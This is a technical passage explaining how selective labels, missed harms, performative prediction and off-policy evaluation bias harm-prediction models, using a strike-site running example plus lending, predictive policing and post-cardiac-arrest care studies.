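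Suppose a kind of building passes when its recorded harm rate is below 10%. If 80% of harm is detected, kinds with true harm rates between 10% and 12.5% would wrongly pass. If only 10% is detected, that range extends from 10% up to 100%, so practically every dangerous kind of building would pass. Collecting more records of the same quality would make the system more confident without correcting the error.

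False alarms about safe kinds of site are the greater problem when detection is good and the system has tried each kind only a few times. Developers can create such short records by dividing sites into many narrow categories. Lending is close to this situation, because a bank learns of nearly every default on its own loans. This may be why lending researchers worry so much about applicants whom banks wrongly refuse. False safety is the greater danger for strikes on buildings, where most harms may go unrecorded.

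Both errors can occur in one system. With perfect detection, the ten-try rule would abandon 8.6% of kinds as dangerous as open ground and 62% of kinds as dangerous as buildings. With the detection rates in the running example, it would abandon 5.8% of the safer kinds and 1.6% of the more dangerous ones. Missed harms therefore lead the rule to abandon slightly fewer safe kinds, but also to keep almost all the dangerous ones.

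### Models that change what they predict

So far the true harm rates have stayed at 5% and 20% whatever the model predicted. In practice people may respond to the predictions, or to the actions that follow from them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

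They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the latest data then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss measures prediction error. If retraining returns the model already in use, that model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model is one that has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself. The two can differ.

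Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The constant ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, and β limits how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the less the parameters can move when the data shift. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten retrainings reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The paper shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is not met.

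A small example from the same paper shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267. Squared error is lowest at the optimal value, μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. A model with θ = 0.4 exaggerates the effect of X, but deploying it moves the true probabilities further from ½, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

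The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering. In learning, a developer lowers a model's error by fitting current data better. In steering, the developer lowers it by changing the world so that the data are easier to fit. The fall in squared error from 0.035 to 0.027 in the running example resembles steering, although the policy changed which sites entered the record, not anyone's behaviour.

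When outcomes change abruptly in response to predictions, retraining may never settle. In another toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is certain if the model's prediction is below ½ and impossible otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 0 and 1, forever. Something similar could happen if an operator evacuated civilians wherever the model predicted high danger. No harm would follow, the next model would predict safety, the operator would stop the evacuations, and the harm would return.

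Convergence is not evidence of safety either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce do not refute them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In the running example, retraining immediately converges to a model that estimates the danger at buildings to be 2%.

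### Retraining on accepted cases

The convergence theorem assumes that the developer sees outcomes for the whole population. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) replaces that assumption with selective labels, using a lender who sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, those whose score reaches a threshold. Under the paper's Proposition 3.1, one round of retraining on accepted applicants can produce parameters as far from those of full-data retraining as the parameter space allows.

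The proof is a single example. Every applicant would repay. Each has a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the lender accepts an applicant if θx ≥ 0.

With everyone's outcomes, the loss to minimise is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

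The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ ≥ 0, the loss rises throughout the allowed range, so θ = 0 minimizes it. That model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and accepts them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. Only applicants with x = +1 are accepted, and they all repay. On their records the loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ grows, so retraining moves θ to B. The distance from the right answer is then B, the full width of the parameter space. The next round starts with the same accepted group and ends at B again.

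If B = 5, the final model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for accepted applicants and 0.7% for rejected ones. The lender turns away nine in ten applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The model's loss is only 0.007 on accepted applicants, but it is 4.5 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0.

No applicant in the example responds to the model, so the error comes entirely from selective labels. The example is extreme because the model has no intercept and cannot represent "everyone repays", so even its best version predicts 50%. The starting point also matters, because a lender who begins at θ = 0 accepts everyone and stays there. An ordinary lender should not expect an error this large, but the proposition rules out any general guarantee that retraining on accepted cases will end up close to the model's best version.

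Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round and credit scores that responded to its decisions. Their own method, which plans for the worst plausible outcomes among rejected applicants, ended closer to the stable model than retraining on accepted cases alone. A baseline that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost identically to retraining on accepted cases. Storing more history is therefore not a reliable fix if every version of the policy has rejected the same people.

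### The predictive policing urn

The best-known model of such a loop comes from policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues set out to explain a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In that simulation, software trained on records of drug crimes in Oakland kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

In a simple model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls represents the crime record. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it and visits the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. More visits to an area therefore lead to more discoveries there, which make further visits more likely.

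If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so chance early on determines how the police divide their time. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B tends to 100%. The paper assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B 52% of visits.

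Reports from residents weaken the effect because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the share of visits to B is about 54% under the paper's formula. This is a large improvement, but it relies on residents in both areas reporting crime at its true rate, whatever the police do.

The runaway occurs because the urn counts crimes without dividing by visits. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how likely the officer was to visit. The system would drop 90% of the crimes discovered in an area police visit 90% of the time, and 10% of those in an area they visit 10% of the time. In simulations with Oakland data, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the correct shares. The results of PredPol, a commercial program, varied widely from run to run without the correction. With it, they stayed around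 the correct ratio but were still noisy.

The repair would not change the estimates in the running example, because the harm model already divides recorded harms by actions. Adjusting for how often the system acted still gives 4% for open ground and 2% for buildings. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair may fail if discovered and reported crime do not track true crime.

Later studies support this. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others on synthetic crime data for Bogotá, which found that districts where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime actually occurred there. It also covers a randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and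 days when analysts did. The trial did not measure where police concentrated after long use of the software, so it does not settle whether the feedback loop operates in practice.

Semsar and colleagues then simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes, also had feedback problems. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but it amplified bias faster, so hot spots policing might do better in a longer simulation. In some versions, the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, which suggests that an auditor can't infer the direction of bias in one city from results in another.

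### Warning signs in a log

| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions move towards cases that staff rarely check, and recorded harm falls | Missed harms make those cases look safe | The actions became safer |
| Outside counts of harm rise while the system's own count falls | Detection is getting worse | Outside coverage improved |
| The system gave up on a kind of case after only a few tries | An unlucky start became permanent | The kind is dangerous |
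| Predictions for some kinds have not changed over several retrainings | No new outcomes are arriving | Conditions are steady |
| Each kind's share of recorded harms follows its share of actions | The model is learning where the system goes | Harm rates are similar everywhere |
| Predictions swing up and down at successive retrainings | People are responding to the model | Samples are small, or harm is seasonal |
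| Retraining from a different early batch leads to a lasting difference in policy | Early chance decided the result | The batches came from different conditions |

An auditor can compare the number of kinds a system has abandoned with the number expected by chance. If every kind had a true harm rate of 5%, a system using the ten-try rule would give up on about 9 kinds out of 100 through bad luck alone. An auditor who found nine abandoned kinds out of 100 would then have little reason to believe that those nine were more harmful than the rest.

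A harmful loop may produce a log with almost none of these signs. In the running example, the recorded rates stay at 4% for open ground and 2% for buildings from one round to the next. The only clue in the log is the move towards buildings, and only someone who knows that detection is poor there would recognize it.

Logs are also weak evidence of whether the model caused a shift in its data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard software for detecting shifts does not show whether the model caused them. The paper's alternative replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals, and tests whether the incoming cases change with it. In simulations, this method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where the model had no influence, and it tended to miss weak influence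 when the intervals were short. Using it on a harm model would mean acting on predictions the developer knows are arbitrary, which is acceptable only where a wrong prediction can do little damage.

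## Correcting for which actions were taken

Before trying a new policy, an operator needs to know roughly how much harm it would do. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how another would perform.

In the running example, suppose the operator is considering acting at all 10,000 sites. The true total would be 1,100 harms, with 300 on open ground and 800 at buildings. The operator doesn't know this and has only a record of 6,600 actions and 240 harms.

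Scaling up the record gives 240/6,600 × 10,000 ≈ 364 harms. This is too low partly because the record lacks 270 harms, and partly because 82% of the actions were taken on open ground, which makes up only 60% of the proposed sites. Even with all 510 harms in the record, scaling up would give only 773. Off-policy methods can correct for the mix of sites but not for the missing harms.

### Inverse propensity weighting

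The propensity is the probability that the logging policy chose a given action in given circumstances. The system acted at 30% of buildings, so each building where it acted stands for 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 buildings. It acted at 90% of open-ground sites, so each of those stands for 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 sites. Counting each harm that many times corrects the mix of buildings and open-ground sites in the data.

For proposal i, let xᵢ be the circumstances, aᵢ the action chosen (which may be to do nothing) and yᵢ the harm. Let π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) be the propensity, and π(aᵢ|xᵢ) the probability that the new policy would choose the same action. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, give the inverse propensity estimate of the new policy's average harm as

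V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

The proof that this works is short. Take one site with circumstances x, and let h(x,a) be the expected harm from action a there. The logging policy chooses a with probability π₀(a|x), so the expected value of the weighted harm is

Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × h(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) h(x,a)

The propensities cancel, and the right-hand side is the average harm the new policy would cause at that site. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the logging would equal the true value.

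The operator's new policy always acts, so π is 1 for acting and 0 for doing nothing.

| | Open ground | Buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity of acting | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| All harms done, reweighted | 270/0.9 = 300 | 240/0.3 = 800 | 1,100 |
| Recorded harms only, reweighted | 216/0.9 = 240 | 24/0.3 = 80 | 320 |

Reweighting would give exactly the right total if the record were complete. With the actual record it gives 320, which is further from the truth than the crude estimate of 364, because it gives more influence to buildings, where the record misses nine harms in ten. An analyst who made only this correction would make the estimate worse and would probably think it had improved. The missing harms need a separate correction, based on detection rates.

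Developers can also use the weights to fit the harm model, by counting each record wᵢ times. Like the repair to the policing urn, this changes nothing if the model already estimates a separate rate for each kind of site, but it matters when the model is too simple to represent those differences. For example, a model with a single harm rate for all sites would predict 7.7% from the unweighted true harms and 11% from the weighted ones.

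### What the proof requires

The analyst must know the propensities. A system that chooses at random can store the probability with each decision, which is much safer than reconstructing it later from old code and settings. If someone entered 0.5 for buildings instead of the correct 0.3, the estimate for buildings would fall from 800 harms to 480.

The logging policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take in the same circumstances. This condition is called overlap. Where it fails, an action the new policy would take has a propensity of zero, so it never appears in the data and its term is missing from the sum in the proof.

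Finally, nothing outside the record may influence both the action and the harm. Suppose that half the buildings are occupied, with a 40% chance of harm, and half are empty, with none. An operator who can see lights in the windows acts at 10% of the occupied buildings and 50% of the empty ones. The overall rate of action is still 30%, but the 1,200 actions now cause only 80 harms. Weighting by 1/0.3 gives an estimate of 267 harms if the operator acted at every building, when the true number is 800. If the record included the lights, the analyst could use the correct propensity for occupied buildings, 0.1, and get 80/0.1 = 800.

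A system that makes its own random choices meets this last condition, as long as the stored propensity reflects everything the system used to choose. The condition can fail if staff cancel some of the chosen actions. The stored propensities then no longer give the probabilities of the actions actually taken, and staff often cancel for reasons that are missing from the record.

### Rare actions and large weights

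Each logged harm from an action with a propensity of 0.01 adds 100 harms to the estimate. If the logging policy had acted at 1% of buildings instead of 30%, it would have acted at about 40 buildings and caused about eight harms. The estimate for the whole policy would still average 1,100 harms, but its standard error would be about 283, compared with 53 in the original example.

A common remedy is clipping, which caps each weight at some maximum M:

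V̂_clip = (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ) yᵢ

This reduces the variance but introduces bias. With M = 10, the eight building harms count as 80 instead of 800, and the total falls to 380. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, analyse a version that raises very small propensities to a minimum value. They show that this underestimates a policy's reward on average, which is a cautious error. When the outcomes are harms, the same clipping underestimates the harm, so the policy looks safer than it is.

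The analyst can avoid this by weighting the harmless outcomes instead and subtracting them from the total. In the example, 32 of the 40 building actions did no harm. With the same cap they count as 320, which leaves 3,680 presumed harms at buildings and 3,980 overall. If the record is complete, the true number of harms lies between the averages of the two clipped estimates. The wide gap between 380 and 3,980 shows that the 40 building actions provide little information once the cap has removed most of their weight.

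Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of proposals:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose that by chance the original system acted at 1,300 buildings instead of 1,200 and caused 260 harms there. The plain estimate would be 1,167. The weights would add up to 10,333 instead of 10,000, so self-normalising would lower the estimate to 1,129. Self-normalising adds a small bias, which shrinks as the data grow. It also makes the estimate harder to analyse because, as London and Sandler note, the estimate is no longer a sum of independent terms.

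The doubly robust estimator starts from a harm model's predictions, ĥ, and uses the weights only to correct their errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

The estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the model is right. If the propensities are right, the second term removes the model's error on average, and if the model is right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights are.

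Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of harm everywhere, and so forecasts 1,000 harms for the new policy. The correction is (270 − 540)/0.9 = −300 for open ground and (240 − 120)/0.3 = +400 for buildings, which brings the estimate to 1,100. If the propensity for buildings is also wrong, at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the estimate is 940. That is still closer to 1,100 than the 780 from plain weighting with the same mistake. A good model also reduces the variance, because the large weights then multiply small errors.

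The estimator is not robust to faulty outcomes. With the recorded harms, the corrections become −360 and −320, and the estimate is 320 again. A perfect harm model would not help, because the second term would lower the estimate for each missed harm, as if the model had predicted too much.

### Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate

Comparing many policies on the same log creates a further problem. The policy with the lowest estimated harm may simply have had luck with a few heavily weighted records. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore add a penalty for uncertainty, and choose the policy that minimises

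V̂_clip + λ √(Var/n)

where Var is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this principle counterfactual risk minimisation. In their tests on several classification tasks, it produced better policies than existing methods did. London and Sandler penalise distance from the logging policy instead, which is simpler and performed about as well. That penalty is sensible only if the logging policy was reasonably good.

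When the outcome is a count of harms, a policy can get the best possible score by doing the opposite of every logged action, and neither the clipped estimate nor the variance penalty prevents this. A policy flexible enough to treat every site differently could act at exactly the 600 open-ground and 2,800 building sites where the system had done nothing. None of its choices would match the logged actions, so every weight would be zero, and the estimate would be zero harms with zero variance. The policy would actually cause about 590 harms.

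Swaminathan and Joachims solve this by shifting the scale so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores −1. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the new score is y − 1. A policy that avoids all the logged data still scores 0, but 0 is now the worst score. The shift amounts to assuming that an action is harmful unless the log contains evidence that it is safe.

### When the system never tried the action

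Many real systems act whenever a predicted risk falls below a threshold. In the running example, a system with a correct harm model and a 10% threshold would act only on open ground, so its propensity to act would be 1 there and 0 at buildings. Outcomes on open ground would get a weight of 1, which changes nothing, and there would be no building outcomes to weight.

For a policy of acting everywhere, the estimate would be 300 harms with a standard error of about 17. The true number is 1,100, but more data would only narrow the interval around 300. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error equals the expected outcome of the untried actions with the sign reversed, so here it is −800. Clipping reduces variance, so it can't correct this bias.

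Overlap also fails when people make the decisions, because some cases seem obvious to everyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in New Hampshire a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases such defendants, reweighting cannot show how they would have behaved.

An auditor can detect the problem without access to the old policy's code. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the average weight over all proposals approaches 1 minus the share of the new policy's choices that the old policy never made. In the threshold example it would be 0.6, because 40% of the new policy's actions would be at buildings. Small propensities make this check noisier. If the system had acted at 1% of buildings, the average weight over 10,000 proposals would typically differ from 1 by about 0.06.

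They also show that learning can fail badly even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad policy earns −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are untried, the method may select that policy. They compare three responses: restricting the actions, extrapolating to the untried ones and restricting the policies.

The most direct response is to forbid any action the logging policy never took. Estimates for the remaining policies are then unbiased, but the system can never learn that some buildings are safe. This approach did poorly in the paper's tests and benefited least from additional data, probably because it often ruled out the best action. It also requires the system to check its earlier policies before each decision. Where little is lost by holding back, these drawbacks may be acceptable for the sake of avoiding harm. In lending,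 however, applicants whom no earlier policy accepted would continue to be rejected.

This rule could also stop a system from doing nothing if it is applied mechanically. A system that has always acted on open ground has never tried doing nothing there, so the rule would require it to keep acting. Developers should exempt any option whose harm they already know, such as leaving a site alone.

Another response is to fill in the missing outcomes, either with a model's predictions or with the worst possible value. The estimate becomes

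V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢyᵢ + Σ_untried a π(a|xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ,a) ]

The bias is then the average error of ĥ on the untried actions, weighted by how often the new policy would take them. The doubly robust estimator fills the gaps in this way automatically. For the threshold example, with every harm recorded, the choices lead to very different answers:

| What the method assumes about buildings | Estimated harms from acting everywhere |
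|---|---|
| No harm (plain weighting) | 300 |
| The average of the other sites (self-normalising) | 500 |
| 5% harm, from a model fitted to open ground (doubly robust) | 500 |
| Certain harm (worst case) | 4,300 |
| *True rate, 20%* | *1,100* |

Plain weighting assigns a value of zero to actions nobody has tried. This is the most pessimistic assumption if the data record rewards and the lowest reward is zero, but the most optimistic if they record harms. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted their rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, plain weighting became much worse. The doubly robust estimator did well in their main tests, but its performance fell as they removed inputs from the harm model.

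The remaining response allows untried actions but limits their total share of the new policy's choices, as measured by the average weight. With a limit of 5%, the new policy could take untried actions at about 500 buildings. If these were ordinary buildings, the actions would cause 100 harms, and the plain estimate would include none of them. The limit also doesn't prevent the policy from choosing the 500 most dangerous buildings, or 500 in one district.

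Sachdeva and colleagues recommend this last approach because it performed consistently well and needs no harm model. But their tests used labelled images and credit card fraud data, where a bad choice only lowered a score. If the outcome is injury, a limit that holds only on average gives little protection to the people at the untried sites. Assuming the worst about untried actions did less well in the tests, but when it is wrong, the system doesn't act. The only way to find out whether the caution was necessary is to try some of those actions under tight limits.

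### Learning from decision-makers who differ

When several people decide similar cases, one may act where another would not. If the cases are assigned at random, these differences can provide outcomes that are missing from a single decision-maker's record, even if people act on factors that nobody records.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It starts with the most lenient decision-maker, the one who acts most often. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 sites at random. One acts at 800, and the other acts at 500 and causes 35 harms. To test a model that would act at 500 sites, an analyst takes the 800 sites where the lenient official acted, removes the 300 that the model rates as most dangerous, and counts the harms at the rest. If there are 20 harms, the model appears to do better than the stricter official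 at the same rate of action.

The comparison leaves out the 200 sites that the lenient official refused. Suppose the model, working alone, would have placed 100 of them among its safest 500, and that acting there does harm 30% of the time because of people nearby whom the official had noticed. With a 4% harm rate at the other 400, the model would cause 16 + 30 = 46 harms and do worse than the stricter official. Contraction therefore works if the model would also refuse whatever the lenient official refused. It can't evaluate a policy that acts more often than that official did.

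A randomised trial can avoid the problem if a person makes the final decision in both arms. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which people decide with or without AI advice. Let F be the share of all cases in which they act and do harm, A the share in which they act, and ℓ the cost of a needless refusal relative to a harm. The difference in overall cost between the arms is

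(1 + ℓ)ΔF − ℓΔA

Random assignment puts the same proportion of safe cases in both arms, so an arm that acts on more of them needlessly refuses fewer by the same amount. We can therefore compare the arms' losses without seeing the outcomes of refused cases. Suppose advice raises the rate of action from 60% to 65% and harms from 5% to 5.5% of all cases. If a needless refusal is a fifth as bad as a harm, the advice changes the average loss by 1.2 × 0.005 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.004, so it helps. If a needless refusal is a tenth as bad, the change is +0.0005, so the advice does slightly more damage than good.

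The result assumes that one decision doesn't affect another case's outcome, and that the outcome depends on the action, not on who or what recommended it. It also needs complete outcome records, or at least detection that doesn't differ misleadingly between the arms. It doesn't extend to an AI system that decides alone. As D'Amour shows, the outcomes of cases that people refused and the system would accept are then unknown, so the data give only a range. Combining the outcomes from both arms gives a narrower range than contraction's comparison with the most lenient one.

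Economists would call the assignment of decision-makers an instrumental variable, because it changes the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out the conditions for using it. The decision-makers must differ in how they decide. Given the recorded features of the case, their assignment must be unrelated to the outcome and to unrecorded features. Who decides must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Night shifts can violate the condition on assignment, because the night staff may receive more dangerous cases.

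With two decision-makers, their formula for the harm rate among cases with the same recorded features reduces to

(F₁ − F₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

where F and A have the same meanings as before. The formula divides the additional harms of the more lenient person by the additional actions. Return to the buildings where half are occupied, with a 40% chance of harm, and the rest are empty. These invented figures show when the formula works:

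| | Acts at empty buildings | Acts at occupied buildings | A | F | Estimate against the strict official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict official | 20% | 10% | 15% | 2% | |
| Lenient official, equally lenient everywhere | 55% | 45% | 50% | 9% | 7/35 = 20% |
| Lenient official, mainly at empty buildings | 80% | 20% | 50% | 4% | 2/35 = 5.7% |

The true rate is 20%. The formula is correct when the lenient official adds the same share of empty and occupied buildings, and wrong when most of the additional actions are at empty ones. Chen and colleagues prove that it is correct only if unrecorded features that change how much the officials differ are uncorrelated with the chance of harm, a condition they consider often implausible. Without this condition, the data from the strict official and the one who favours empty buildings show only that the harm rate is between 4% and 54%.

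They tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one to each case at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans that the officer refused. Inverse propensity weighting did about as well as ignoring the selection, because the officers' decisions depended partly on a factor missing from the data. A method based on the worst outcome within the possible range did better, and its advantage grew as the missing factor became more important. It even outperformed the exact formula when that formula's condition held, perhaps because a ratio of two small differences is hard to estimate.

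Studies of judges often make a different assumption, called monotonicity, that a stricter judge would jail everyone whom a more lenient judge would jail. This can fail when judges differ in skill, because a strict judge who is good at recognising danger may release a harmless defendant whom a lenient but less perceptive judge would jail. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) considers a weaker version that requires a consistent ordering only among judges who share certain recorded characteristics. This allows skill to differ between groups of judges, but leaves fewer comparisons to learn from.

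### Treating agreement as an outcome

If every expert refuses a certain kind of case, there are no differences between experts to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence about the outcome. They first fit a model that predicts whether experts will act. Where the predicted probability of action is below a small threshold (5% in their experiments), they fill in the outcome that the refusal implies. Inverse propensity weighting can then correct the remaining imbalance, provided that the experts didn't rely on unrecorded information.

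In the child maltreatment data, this step didn't change overall performance on the real outcomes, because few calls fell below the threshold. It improved performance on the partly invented outcomes, but the researchers had constructed those so that the confident refusals were correct. The experiment therefore shows that the method can use experts' judgement when it is good, but it doesn't show that experts are usually right when they agree.

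De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, accept that experts may agree because they share a mistake or prejudice, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. Their later method also checks whether an apparent consensus reflects the past decisions of many experts or only one or two. This helps when each case has had a single reviewer, but it can't reveal an error that all the experts make.

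Rules can produce agreement without anyone judging the risk. If the law bars release for everyone arrested on a certain charge, every judge will refuse it, even to defendants who would have caused no trouble. Similarly, staff may refuse to strike a hospital on a list of protected sites even when it is empty. Recording each refusal as "harm" would teach the model which sites are protected rather than which strikes would cause harm. Before using agreement as an outcome, a developer should therefore separate refusals that a rule required from those a person chose.

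### When treatment removes the outcome

A recent medical study shows how much a model's predictions can depend on cases without a usable outcome. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in coma after cardiac arrest at one American hospital, aiming to predict whether a patient would recover if treatment continued. For 1,429 patients, the records couldn't show whether they would have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and in the other 562 cases organ failure or another cardiac arrest intervened.

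Earlier researchers often counted such deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those records may largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. If doctors then rely on its predictions, they may withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths will appear to confirm the model. Shen and colleagues also doubt that reweighting can solve the problem, because the decision to stop treatment depends on the same prognosis the model is supposed to provide, and perhaps on unrecorded bedside observations.

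They used assessments from an earlier study instead. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues trained neural networks that gave these estimates different amounts of influence. They then measured performance separately for patients with known and unknown outcomes:

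| Influence of the experts' estimates | Ranking of known cases (AUROC, higher is better) | Squared error on known cases | Average gap from experts on unknown cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who didn't. The three models have practically the same AUROC, but on the patients with unknown outcomes, the first differs from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points and the last by only 5. A hospital that compared the models on AUROC alone would not see this difference.

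Closer agreement with the experts made the forecasts much less accurate. Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so a forecast of 68% for everyone would have had a squared error of 0.218. Both models that used the experts' estimates had larger errors. The model strongly influenced by the experts gave low chances of recovery even to patients who had recovered.

The experts' pessimism has some support in the records. Two thirds of the patients with unknown outcomes had the most severe category of coma, close to the 69% among those known to have done badly and far above the 9% among those who recovered. But the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who stopped treatment, and Shen and colleagues don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth. The 41-point gap could therefore reflect an overconfident model, overly pessimistic experts, or both.

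A developer of a harm model can run a similar check by sampling sites where the system never acts and asking people who know those sites to estimate the danger there. The developer should report the results separately from the model's error on known outcomes, because a single combined score could hide a large disagreement about the untried sites. It also helps if the reviewers had no part in the original refusals.

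## Correcting for harms that were not recorded

Reweighting by propensity gave an estimate of 320 harms for a policy of acting everywhere, but the true number is 1,100. Correcting for unrecorded harms requires information about how they go unrecorded, which the record alone rarely provides.

### Three ways for an outcome to go missing

Suppose for now that the software leaves an unknown outcome blank. Outcomes are missing completely at random if every action's outcome is equally likely to be blank, for example because a disk failure destroyed a tenth of the inspection reports regardless of their contents. The surviving reports still give unbiased estimates of the harm rates, though slightly less precise ones.

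Outcomes are missing at random if the chance that an outcome is missing depends only on recorded information. This would be the case if the inspectors who checked a random 10% of building sites also checked a random 80% of open-ground sites. The harm rate among all checked sites would be 5.4%, below the true 7.7%, because so few of them would be building sites. But the rate for each type would be correct, so the analyst only needs to analyze the two types separately.

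Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. The uncounted deaths in collapsed buildings are an example. Suppose crews always file a report after a harmless action, but only half the time after a harmful one. If the true harm rate is 20%, the reports might show 120 harms in 1,080 actions, or 11%. Health surveys have a similar problem. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* cites evidence that people who know or suspect that they are HIV positive are more likely to decline a test.

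Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, prove that dropping incomplete cases can still give a correct evaluation of a policy if outcomes are missing at random, but may give a biased one if they are missing not at random (MNAR). They add that analysts cannot tell from the observed data which applies. Analysts have to decide from what they know about how outcomes are recorded.

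### Harm rate times detection rate

A record that enters missed harms as "no harm" is always MNAR, because only harms go missing. With no false alarms, it shows only the product of the harm rate and the detection rate, so the recorded 2% at buildings fits many different combinations:

| Harm rate | Detection rate | Recorded harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
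| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Statisticians say that the harm rate is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not pin it down.

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. In a harm record, the recorded harms are the positive examples. The "no harm" entries are unlabelled, since any of them could be a missed harm. Bekker and Davis remark that treating all unlabelled examples as negative is obviously wrong but common in practice. (This literature calls the detection rate a "propensity score". It is unrelated to the propensity of an action.)

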